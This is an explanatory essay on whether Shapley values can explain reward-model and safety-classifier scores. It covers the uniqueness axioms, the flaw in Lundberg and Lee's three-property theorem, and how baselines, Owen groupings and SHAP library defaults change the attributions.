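# Can Shapley values explain a reward model's scores? The axioms and the choice of baseline

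## Reward models, safety classifiers and the Shapley formula

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score, which estimates how much people would like that response. AI developers use the reward model to score a chatbot's responses, and training shifts the chatbot toward responses that score well. A safety classifier also returns a number without an explanation, but it scores a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe, and a company can then block the unsafe ones.

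Shapley values are one way to get closer to the reason for a score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. When researchers apply the rule to text, it divides a score among units, which can be tokens (words or pieces of words), phrases or sentences. Each unit's share of the score is called its attribution. The usual reason for trusting the rule is a uniqueness theorem. But using the rule requires scores for texts with some units missing, and researchers have to decide how to represent the missing units.

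### Training on comparisons

Reward models learn from people's choices between responses to the same prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking gave the researchers 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and trained the rest to output a single score for the whole response. In the most common design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small added layer computes that score from the network's internal state at the last token.

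The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the probability that response A beats response B for prompt x becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

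Training minimises −log σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), averaged over pairs in which people chose A. If the reward model gives the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula puts the probability of the human choice at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, count this as a particular obstacle to explaining reward models, since most explanation methods need an output that is meaningful on its own.

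### Scoring safety

A safety classifier typically learns from labels on single texts instead of comparisons. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates prompt moderation, which is classifying whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which is classifying whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The two labels can differ within one conversation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who safely asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that gives an unsafe reply, recommending stealing one from the zoo. Their classifier is a language model that they fine-tuned to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score.

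Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) works in a similar way. Its input includes a written policy, the text to check, and a question about whether the text violates the policy. The score compares the log likelihoods, LL, of the answers "Yes" and "No". With the settings that Google used in its evaluation, the probability of a violation is

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})}}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})} + e^{LL(\text{No})}} = \sigma\big(LL(\text{Yes}) - LL(\text{No})\big)$$

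The difference inside the last bracket is the logit. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but both terms here concern a single text. A logit of zero therefore means even odds of a violation, whereas a reward score of zero has no built-in meaning.

### Who wants attributions, and for what

Auditing is the most obvious use. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, argue that reviewers may need to see the rationale behind a blocked prompt in order to check it against company policy or the law. They contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?" If a classifier blocks the question about the computer, an auditor would like to know whether the word "kill" was enough by itself. (They do not rely on Shapley values for this. They warn that SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based methods, may give unfaithful explanations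 because it works after the fact, and they trained their classifier to mark the relevant words itself.)

Spurious cues, features that should not affect the score, can also change it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When the hedge was on the correct answer, accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also favoured wrong answers without the hedge over the same wrong answers with it. Agreement with a slanted prompt can also raise the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of such prompts. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

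Ideally, an attribution method would give that hedge a clearly negative value. Length is harder to attribute. Fein and colleagues found length-related bias in all five models, with an older model rewarding long-winded answers and several newer ones penalising them. But length is a property of the whole response, so it is not obvious which unit's attribution should reveal the bias.

Guessing at causes by reading the responses is a weak alternative. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and name behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. They then tested each suggestion by rewriting the responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Both predictions held for 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions,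 and for 38% to 48% of those from explainers that He and colleagues trained on the reward models' own feedback.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot may write 300 tokens and receive one reward at the end, with no indication of which tokens earned it. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to spread the reward over tokens, and *SCAR* (2025) likewise treats pieces of the response as players who share the reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) has the same aim but uses a simpler quantity, the effect of swapping one token for a padding token, estimated from gradients. A bad attribution does more damage here than in an audit, because it directly affects what the chatbot learns, even if nobody reads or believes it.

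### "I like apples"

The first step in computing Shapley values for a text is to divide it into n units. A coalition is a subset S of these units that is kept while the others are treated as absent. The value function v assigns a score v(S) to every coalition, including v(∅) for the empty coalition and v(N) for the full text. In *SCAR*, for instance, v(S) is the reward model's score for the kept units joined in their original order. Game theorists call the complete list of scores, one per coalition, the game.

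Koo and colleagues give a toy example with the text "I like apples". They put a mask token, a placeholder symbol, wherever a token is absent, and they made up the following scores:

| Tokens kept | Score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

A token's contribution to the score depends on which other tokens are present. "I" adds 0.4 to the score of "like" alone but only 0.1 to the score of "apples" alone. For this reason, two simple ways of dividing the full text's score of 2.1 among its tokens give the wrong total. Removing each token in turn from the full text lowers the score by 0.4 for "I", 0.8 for "like" and 1.2 for "apples", which add up to 2.4. Scoring each token alone gives 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2, which add up to 2.0.

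Shapley's rule is to average over all the orders in which the units could arrive. Start from the empty text, add the tokens one at a time, and credit each with the change in score at the moment it arrives:

| Order of arrival | Credit to "I" | Credit to "like" | Credit to "apples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, like, apples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| I, apples, like | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| like, I, apples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
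| like, apples, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| apples, I, like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| apples, like, I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Average** | **0.317** | **0.617** | **1.167** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 2.1. They have to, since every row of the table climbs from 0 to 2.1 and merely splits the climb differently. (Where the empty text has a score other than zero, the values sum to v(N) − v(∅).) In symbols, with π running over all n! orders and Pᵢ(π) standing for the units that come before unit i in order π,

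$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\big]$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. "I" arrives after both other tokens in two of the six rows, for example, and the change is 0.4 both times. Grouping the repeats gives the subset form of the same formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

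The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With three tokens it equals 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other tokens, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. The Shapley value for "I" is therefore 0.3/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.1/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.317. In the appendix by Koo and colleagues, two intermediate lines have numbers that do not come from their table (0.6 − 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.7), but the final sum uses the right ones.

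Exact computation requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 8 scores for three tokens, about a million for twenty sentences, and roughly 10⁶⁰ for a 200-token response, so in practice people sample random orders and average the credits over them. Each order takes about n calls to the reward model. Because the credits in any single order already add up to the right total, sampling error affects only how the total is divided among the units.

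Koo and colleagues use a shortcut called Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that keeps grouped tokens together and requires a number of calls that grows with the square of the length. Owen values do not always equal Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues state that the two give the same solution. In their own example, if "I" and "like" form a group and must be added consecutively, only four of the six orders remain, and the averages become 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20. These differ only slightly from the Shapley values.

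### Building the game and solving it

The calculation has two steps. The first, building the game, turns a reward model into a table of v(S). This requires a masking scheme, a full rule for what text to score when some units are absent. The second, solving the game, turns that table into Shapley values. The uniqueness theorem applies only to the second step. Given the table, the Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions.

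A reward model alone doesn't determine every score in the table, because it scores texts, and removing "like" from "I like apples" doesn't specify what text to score. Koo and colleagues replace the missing word with a mask token. *SCAR* deletes the word, leaving "I apples", and warns that scoring incomplete sequences "requires careful consideration". One could also substitute another verb and score "I eat apples". Jiang and colleagues say that an altered response should be a well-formed sentence, which in their view rules out replacing tokens or words at random. They have a language model rewrite the response along qualities such as helpfulness or clarity.

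This choice can change the Shapley values considerably. Suppose someone deletes absent tokens instead of masking them, and the reward model then scores the ungrammatical "I apples" at 0.1 instead of 1.3 while, for simplicity, the other seven scores stay the same. The Shapley values are now 0.117 for "I", 1.017 for "like" and 0.967 for "apples". "Like" replaces "apples" as the most important token, although the reward model, the sentence and its score of 2.1 have not changed. Both sets of values are correct for their respective games, and the theorem applies to both.

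With a safety classifier, building the game also requires choosing a scale for the scores. For example, a prompt might have two suspicious phrases and a logit of −4 with neither, −2 with only the milder one, 0 with only the stronger one and 2 with both. On the logit scale, the phrases' Shapley values are 2 and 4, so the milder phrase gets a third of the total. Converting the same scores to probabilities first gives values of about 0.24 and 0.62, which lowers the milder phrase's share to 28%.

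The Shapley formula gives one set of values for each game, but many games can be defined for a single reward score. It remains open whether any of them is the right one for explaining the score and, if so, what could justify choosing it.

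## The case that the axioms leave only one attribution

Choosing a masking scheme and a scale gives every coalition a score, but it leaves infinitely many ways to divide the full text's score among its units. One could split the 2.1 equally among "I", "like" and "apples", or credit each token with the change in score as the text grows from left to right. The case for Shapley values rests on a proof that only one division meets a few conditions that any sensible division should meet, not on whether the averaging formula looks reasonable. Anyone who prefers a different division therefore has to say which condition they would give up.

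### Shapley's axioms

Shapley published three axioms in 1953. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with efficiency worded so that players who make no difference also get nothing. Later writers usually treat that last part as a separate axiom, which makes four. Write φᵢ(v) for the attribution that a rule gives to unit i in the game v. The axioms are:

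- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where v + w is the game whose score for each coalition is the sum of its scores in v and w.

This form assumes that v(∅) = 0. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that the assumption loses no generality, because subtracting v(∅) from every score leaves all the marginal contributions unchanged.

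Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms. The credits in each order add up to v(N), and a dummy gets zero credit in every order. If two units contribute equally to every coalition, swapping them in every order swaps their credits, so their averages are equal. Since each credit is a difference between two scores, the credits for v + w are the sums of the credits for v and w.

### Why no other rule satisfies them

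Proving that only the averaging rule satisfies the axioms takes more work. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives the classic proof in full. The proof breaks a game into pieces so simple that the axioms determine the attribution in each one.

The pieces are called unanimity games. For a group of units R, the unanimity game u_R gives a coalition 1 if it contains every unit in R and 0 otherwise. A classifier that reacted to a three-word phrase, and only when all three words were present, would behave like this. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games:

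$$v = \sum_{R \neq \emptyset} c_R\,u_R, \qquad c_R = v(R) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq R} c_T$$

The coefficient c_R is the part of R's score that its smaller groups do not account for. "I" scores 0.3 and "like" scores 0.5, but together they score 0.9, so the pair has a coefficient of 0.1. We can calculate the coefficients for single units first, then for pairs, then for larger groups. Each coefficient has only one possible value, so there is only one way to write the sum.

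Now apply the axioms to a single piece, c_R u_R. Units outside R never change its score, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The units in R all contribute equally, so by symmetry they get equal amounts. By efficiency those amounts add up to c_R. Each unit in R must therefore get c_R divided by the number of units in R, and this holds for negative coefficients too. For "I like apples" the pieces are as follows:

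| Group R | Coefficient | Amount for each token in R |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| I, apples | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| like, apples | 0 | 0 |
| I, like, apples | 0.2 | 0.067 |

Additivity finishes the proof, because a unit's attribution in the whole game has to be the sum of its attributions in the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|}$$

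For "I" this is 0.3 + 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.067 = 0.317, which equals the average over the six orders. Any rule that satisfies the axioms must give this sum. The averaging rule satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

The proof needs only the scores of one text under one reward model. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, where a subgame is the original table of scores with some units permanently out of play. In the example, the piece for "I" and "like" is the subgame with those two tokens minus the subgames with each token alone. This result answers a sceptic who objects that the proof relies on artificial games because no real reward model scores text like a unanimity game.

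### Young's theorem

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. The game theorist H. P. Young avoided it in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), a working paper whose main result he published in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This condition compares two games, v and w, with the same units. If unit i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then φᵢ(v) must be at least as large as φᵢ(w). Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

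The proof needs only one consequence of strong monotonicity, which game theorists call marginality. If a unit has the same marginal contributions in two games, it must get the same attribution in both, since neither attribution can be smaller than the other.

The argument is an induction on the number of nonzero coefficients c_R. If there are none, every coalition scores zero, all units are interchangeable, and efficiency gives each of them zero. Now suppose that the theorem holds for all games with fewer nonzero coefficients than v. Take a unit i that does not belong to every group with a nonzero coefficient. Removing a group without i from the sum leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged. By marginality, i gets the same attribution as in a game with fewer coefficients, and there the rule already agrees with the Shapley value. Any remaining units belong to every group with a nonzero coefficient,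 which makes them interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal amounts and efficiency fixes the total, so they too get their Shapley values. (Young's own version is a little longer because he works with superadditive games, in which separate coalitions never lose by joining. The toy reward model breaks that condition: "I" and "apples" score 0.3 and 1.2 alone but only 1.3 together.)

Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, has a different proof that shows more directly how the three conditions pin down a number. His method is to move from the original game to more symmetrical ones, keeping one unit's marginal contributions fixed at each step. Applied to the token "I", it might go like this:

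| Tokens kept | Original game | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| apples | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| I, like | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| I, apples | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| like, apples | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

All three tokens are interchangeable in game B, so each gets a third of −0.4, or −0.133. "Apples" has the same marginal contributions in games A and B, so it gets −0.133 in game A as well. That leaves 0.633 for "I" and "like", which are interchangeable in game A and get 0.317 each. "I" has the same marginal contributions in game A and the original game, so it must get 0.317 in the original. This derivation doesn't average over orders or add two games together.

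The dummy and additivity properties follow from Young's theorem. The theorem is probably the strongest version of the uniqueness argument, because someone who doubts additivity can reach the same Shapley values without assuming it.

### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

Neither theorem mentions machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, supplied the link that most users of Shapley values now rely on, and they named their method SHAP. They begin with what they call an additive explanation, a simple model g that approximates the real model f around one input x:

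$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here z′ is a list of M ones and zeros that records which units are present. Since f can't score such a list directly, a mapping hₓ turns it into a real input. With deletion, for example, (1, 0, 1) becomes "I apples". The score of a coalition is then v(S) = f(hₓ(z′)), so choosing hₓ means choosing a masking scheme. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods have this additive form, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs.

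They then listed three properties that the attributions should have. Write x′ for the list that corresponds to the input x itself.

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ, so the explanation reproduces the model's actual output.
- Missingness: if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit's marginal contributions all stay the same or increase, its attribution does not decrease.

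If φ₀ is the score when every unit is absent, local accuracy is the efficiency axiom, and consistency is Young's strong monotonicity. Lundberg and Lee did not include symmetry among their three properties. They argued in their supplement that consistency already implied it, and concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties.

If this result were right, it would be very useful for choosing between methods, because every additive method that gives different numbers from Shapley values would have to violate local accuracy, missingness or consistency. Lundberg and Lee drew that conclusion. Since all six existing methods satisfy missingness, they said that the ones not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

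### Missingness is a different condition from dummy

Missingness applies only to units that are absent from the input x. When we explain the score of a complete response, every unit is present, x′ contains only ones, and the property has no effect. If the units were instead all the words in a dictionary, for example, a short response would have zeros for most of them, and missingness would keep the unused words from getting credit. The property also does little to distinguish SHAP from earlier local methods. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by Lundberg and co-authors, all the ones they knew of satisfy it.

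Some later papers use the same word for the dummy axiom. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) defines missingness as the condition that a feature gets zero if adding it to any coalition leaves the prediction unchanged. That condition is much more useful for text. Take the response "I really like apples" and suppose that "really" changes the score of no coalition. By the dummy axiom it gets zero. Lundberg and Lee's missingness doesn't apply to it at all, because the word is there. (The vocabulary is confusing in other ways too. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses "additivity" as another name for local accuracy, although Shapley's additivity axiom is about sums of games.)

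### The three properties do not suffice

The theorem is false as Lundberg and Lee printed it. An appendix to *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. The model multiplies three features, x₁x₂x₃. All three equal 1 in the input, but in the population each is nearly always 0. Shapley values give each feature about 1/3. Another method always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change in the output. Its attributions are about 0, 0 and 1, because the output stays close to 0 until the last feature is added. This method also satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

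van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, has a smaller example. There are two units, both present, with v(∅) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(1,2) = 3. Let unit 2 always arrive first. It gets v(2) − v(∅) = 1, and unit 1 then gets v(1,2) − v(2) = 2. These add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. Missingness has no effect because neither unit is absent. Consistency holds as well, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution. If all of unit 1's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, then so does that one.

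The two units have identical effects in this game, but a fixed order gives one twice as much as the other. Unit 1 gets 1 in one order and 2 in the other. Shapley values average the two orders, so each unit gets 1.5. Symmetry is the only condition that distinguishes this answer from the fixed-order one.

For "I like apples", each of the six rows in the table of arrival orders satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties, as long as one uses the same order for every model. Any weighted average of the rows with fixed weights also satisfies them. The three properties alone therefore allow any attribution for "I" from 0.1 to 0.4. Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in the supplement where Lundberg and Lee swap two units. The swap gives the result they want only if the rule already treats the units alike, which is what they were trying to prove.

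*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still states the three-property result as a theorem, five years after Sundararajan and Najmi published their counterexample. The mistaken claim has also led to at least one invalid inference. *Explainable AI for Trees* concludes that the Saabas method, an earlier way of explaining tree models, must violate consistency because it satisfies local accuracy but does not average over all orderings. The Saabas method does violate consistency, as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) had already reported. But using a single order can't be the whole reason, since van Batenburg's rule also uses a single order and is consistent.

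### The repaired theorem

Adding symmetry to the list almost fixes the problem, but not when some units are absent from the input. Another of van Batenburg's examples has two units, of which only unit 1 is present, and the scores are v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(1,2) = 2. Unit 2 gets zero by missingness. The two units contribute equally to every coalition, so by symmetry unit 1 also gets zero. But local accuracy requires unit 1 to get 1, so no attribution can satisfy all three conditions. The formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem has a related fault, because its weights also count the absent units. In a game where two of three units are present and should share 2 points, van Batenburg calculates that the printed formula gives them half a point each.

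In the thesis, van Batenburg solves this by ignoring absent units. Restricted symmetry compares only units present in the input, and only by their effect on coalitions of present units. Restricted consistency likewise uses only coalitions of present units. Van Batenburg proves that exactly one explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency, and that it consists of the Shapley values, with zeros for the absent units. The proof subtracts the score of the empty coalition to get a game with v(∅) = 0. It then shows that the explanation can depend only on that game, translates each property into the matching condition from Young's theorem, and applies the theorem.

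When a reward model scores a complete response and every token is a unit, no unit is absent and the restrictions make no difference. The repaired theorem is then Young's theorem in different notation. The mistake therefore weakens the uniqueness argument very little. The argument needs one more axiom than Lundberg and Lee thought, and few people would object to that axiom.

### Does a reward score need these axioms?

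Shapley was dividing payoffs among players who could object to their share. Tokens can't object, so the axioms need a different defence. A reasonable test of an axiom is whether attributions that violate it would mislead someone about the reward model or lead them to train a chatbot badly.

Efficiency is useful for spreading a reward over tokens for training, as Koo and colleagues do, because the chatbot's total reward should equal the reward model's score. Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as part of framing the attribution problem, because the aim is to account for the whole difference in the output. But an auditor may only want to know what would happen to the score without "I". The drop of 0.4 is the answer, even though such drops don't add up to the full score.

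Symmetry is easier to defend. If either of two phrases in a prompt is enough for a safety classifier to block it, the score is 1 with one phrase or both and 0 with neither. Adding the phrases in a fixed order gives the first the full point and the second nothing, and an auditor who believed those numbers would think the second phrase was harmless. Shapley values give each phrase half a point. Removing one phrase at a time would be worse still, since the score stays at 1 each time and both phrases seem irrelevant. Text, unlike a group of players, does have a natural order, and crediting tokens from left to right would make sense for someone who wants to know how the score develops as the response grows. But the usual reward model computes its score at the last token, with the whole response available, so there isn't much reason to let reading order decide which tokens get credit for a joint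 effect.

Hardly anyone would reject the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it is natural to give zero to a feature the model never uses. But the axiom rarely applies, because in a large neural network nearly every token changes the score of some coalition by a tiny amount and so isn't a dummy. The Shapley formula still keeps the attributions of such tokens small because it averages marginal contributions. A token that never moves a score by more than 0.01 can't get an attribution larger than 0.01. The axiom also concerns the game rather than the network, so a word that the network ignores can still get credit if the gaps left by absent words are filled with plausible text.

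Narahari motivates additivity with a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected payoff before the toss should equal the average of the payoffs after winning and after losing it, weighted by their probabilities. Likewise, if a company averages the scores of two reward models, it would be odd if the attributions for the combined score were not the average of the two models' attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the axiom similarly, arguing that attributions force a linear form onto the model, so they should at least preserve any linear structure it already has.

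Additivity's treatment of interactions is harder to justify. "I" and "apples" together score 0.2 less than the sum of their separate scores, and the Shapley value takes 0.1 from each. Someone might prefer to divide the loss in proportion to the tokens' own scores, which would take 0.04 from "I" and 0.16 from "apples". Additivity excludes this because how we split one piece of the game can't depend on the other pieces. It's not clear that the proportional split would mislead anyone. Young's theorem doesn't assume additivity but leads to the same equal split, so a critic of that split has to reject strong monotonicity instead (or symmetry, which seems less promising).

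Strong monotonicity began as a condition about incentives. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that it discourages players from strategically underperforming, but tokens can't act strategically, so this reason doesn't apply to them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* gives a different reason, that increasing a feature's influence on a model should never lower the feature's attribution. This would matter to a company checking whether a retrained reward model penalises hedging more than the old version, because a method that violates this condition could show the penalty shrinking when it had grown.

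The guarantee is weak in practice because it applies only if the hedge's marginal contribution has moved in the same direction for every coalition. With twenty sentences, that means 524,288 comparisons for each sentence, and the differences between two separately trained networks will hardly ever all go the same way. If even one goes the other way, the axiom does not restrict how the two attributions compare.

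The proofs use strong monotonicity mainly for marginality, the condition that a token's attribution depends only on that token's own marginal contributions. Young described marginality as a condition of independence more than of monotonicity. The word "attribution" can mean either how much a token changes the score or how important the token is relative to the others. Marginality seems right for the first meaning but less obviously right for the second.

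### The mapping that fills in absent units

Even someone who accepts every axiom has to choose the mapping hₓ before the theorem can produce a number. Lundberg and Lee claim uniqueness only for a given mapping, and van Batenburg also fixes the mapping before proving anything. Each axiom compares two units in one game or two models under the same mapping, but none compares one model under two mappings. Masking and deletion could therefore give "like" different attributions in the earlier example without violating any axiom.

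The thesis also assumes that different coalitions always produce different inputs. Deletion can break this assumption, because removing either "very" from "very very good" leaves the same text, whereas a mask token would show which one was gone. The game theorists' results still hold, because they apply to tables of scores regardless of how the tables were produced. But the proof for models needs a model for every table, and no model can produce a table that gives those two coalitions different scores. Restricting the set of games can stop the axioms from singling out one rule. Pintér mentions that Shapley's axioms do so for monotone games, where adding a player never lowers the score, but not for strictly monotone games, where adding a player always raises it.

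Lundberg and Lee separately recommended a mapping that gives each coalition the model's expected output given the units that are present, which makes SHAP values a form of conditional Shapley. Whether their theorem holds does not depend on which mapping is used. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the axioms never justified Lundberg and Lee's choice. They prove their own uniqueness result for baseline Shapley, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

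## How Shapley values are applied to reward models and safety classifiers

Researchers who apply Shapley values to these models must choose a baseline, and most cover that choice in a sentence or two. Much of the work is about training, and it usually tests how good the trained chatbot is rather than whether the attributions are true. The table compares four systems. The last does not compute Shapley values, but its creators tested how much it matters what a token is replaced with.

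| System | Units | Replacement for absent units | Computation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCAR* | Tokens, phrases or sentences | Empty spaces | Owen values | Reward after training, AI judges |
| Koo and colleagues | Tokens | Mask token in the toy example, unspecified for the experiments | Owen values, then a softmax | Reward after training, AI judges |
| Islam and Surdeanu | Pieces of words, added up to words | Unspecified | SHAP | Match with labelled unsafe words |
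| *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* | Tokens | Padding token, one swap at a time | Gradient estimate | Accuracy after training |

### SCAR's game

*SCAR* divides only the response into units and keeps the prompt whole in every coalition. The units are single tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases found by a parser (such as noun and verb phrases) in medium ones, and sentences in long ones.

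The paper formally defines absent units as deleted, but its implementation replaces them with empty spaces. The researchers call this a practical approximation to having the chatbot write new text for the gaps. They also set v(∅) to 0 instead of scoring a blank response, which shifts every unit's value by the same amount.

The chatbot receives each unit's value as a reward when it finishes writing that unit. A setting called α controls how much of the reward arrives this way, and the rest still comes at the end. The researchers used α = 0.8 for two of their three tasks. With that setting, the Shapley values for "I like apples" would give rewards of about 0.25 for "I" and 0.49 for "like". The reward for "apples" would be 1.35, which includes the 0.42 held back for the end.

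In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot writes a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" gets 4.0 and "powerful" gets 2.2, as one would hope. But "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5. The scoring model may really react that way to "sit", or the result may come from replacing words with spaces, and we can't tell which from the values alone.

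### Owen values

*SCAR* uses Owen values to save computation, as do Koo and colleagues. Guillermo Owen introduced this variant of Shapley values in 1977 for games in which the players already belong to groups, and the members of each group must arrive consecutively. If the groups themselves form larger groups, the same rule applies at every level. Eight tokens can arrive in 40,320 orders, but only 128 of these respect a grouping into pairs, pairs of pairs and so on. The calculation needs far fewer calls to the reward model because it keeps every other group wholly present or wholly absent while it tries out the subsets of one group.

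The result depends on the grouping. In "I like apples", the Owen value of "I" is 0.30 if it forms a group with "like", but 0.35 if "like" and "apples" form one. This difference is small, but some games have much larger ones. Suppose a safety classifier gives a prompt a score of 1 if it names a victim and contains at least one of two threats, and 0 otherwise. The threats are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal Shapley values:

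| Phrase | Shapley value | Owen value, second threat grouped with victim |
|---|---|---|
| First threat | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second threat | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Victim | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The first threat gets no credit because the parser put it in a different group. It could get credit only if it were added between the victim and the second threat, and the grouping doesn't allow that order.

Koo and colleagues are wrong to treat Owen values and Shapley values as equivalent, although the two agree in special cases, such as when each unit adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. In general, Owen values keep efficiency, dummy and additivity but guarantee symmetry only between units in the same group and between whole groups. They are the unique rule for that weaker set of axioms, so someone who uses them can't appeal to Shapley's theorem without also defending the grouping. A grammatical parse may be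 a reasonable way to group text, since "not" and "safe" in "not safe" arguably belong together, but it is another choice that the reward model does not determine.

Later training methods vary this approach. *SSVPO* treats the steps of a mathematical solution as units and measures each step's contribution by reordering the steps. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley-based training to language models that make personalised recommendations.

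### The SHAP library's defaults

The *SCAR* researchers computed their values with the SHAP library, the open-source software that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Someone who runs the library on text without choosing a baseline still gets one. According to the documentation, SHAP replaces absent tokens with the tokenizer's own mask token if there is one, and otherwise with an ellipsis. (A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.)

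Models in the BERT family have a mask token because they were trained partly to fill in masked words. Most chatbots, and the reward models built from them, have no such token, so removing "like" from "I like apples" typically gives "I … apples" by default. An ellipsis is ordinary punctuation, and a reward model might well treat it as a sign of hesitation or an unfinished thought. *SCAR* uses an empty space, which is neither default, so it must have supplied its own replacement.

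Another setting controls whether a run of absent tokens becomes one placeholder or many. If only the last word of a long response remains, it could follow a single ellipsis or a long row of them. With a single placeholder, the text gets much shorter as units disappear, which could matter a lot for the reward models in which Fein and colleagues found length-related bias.

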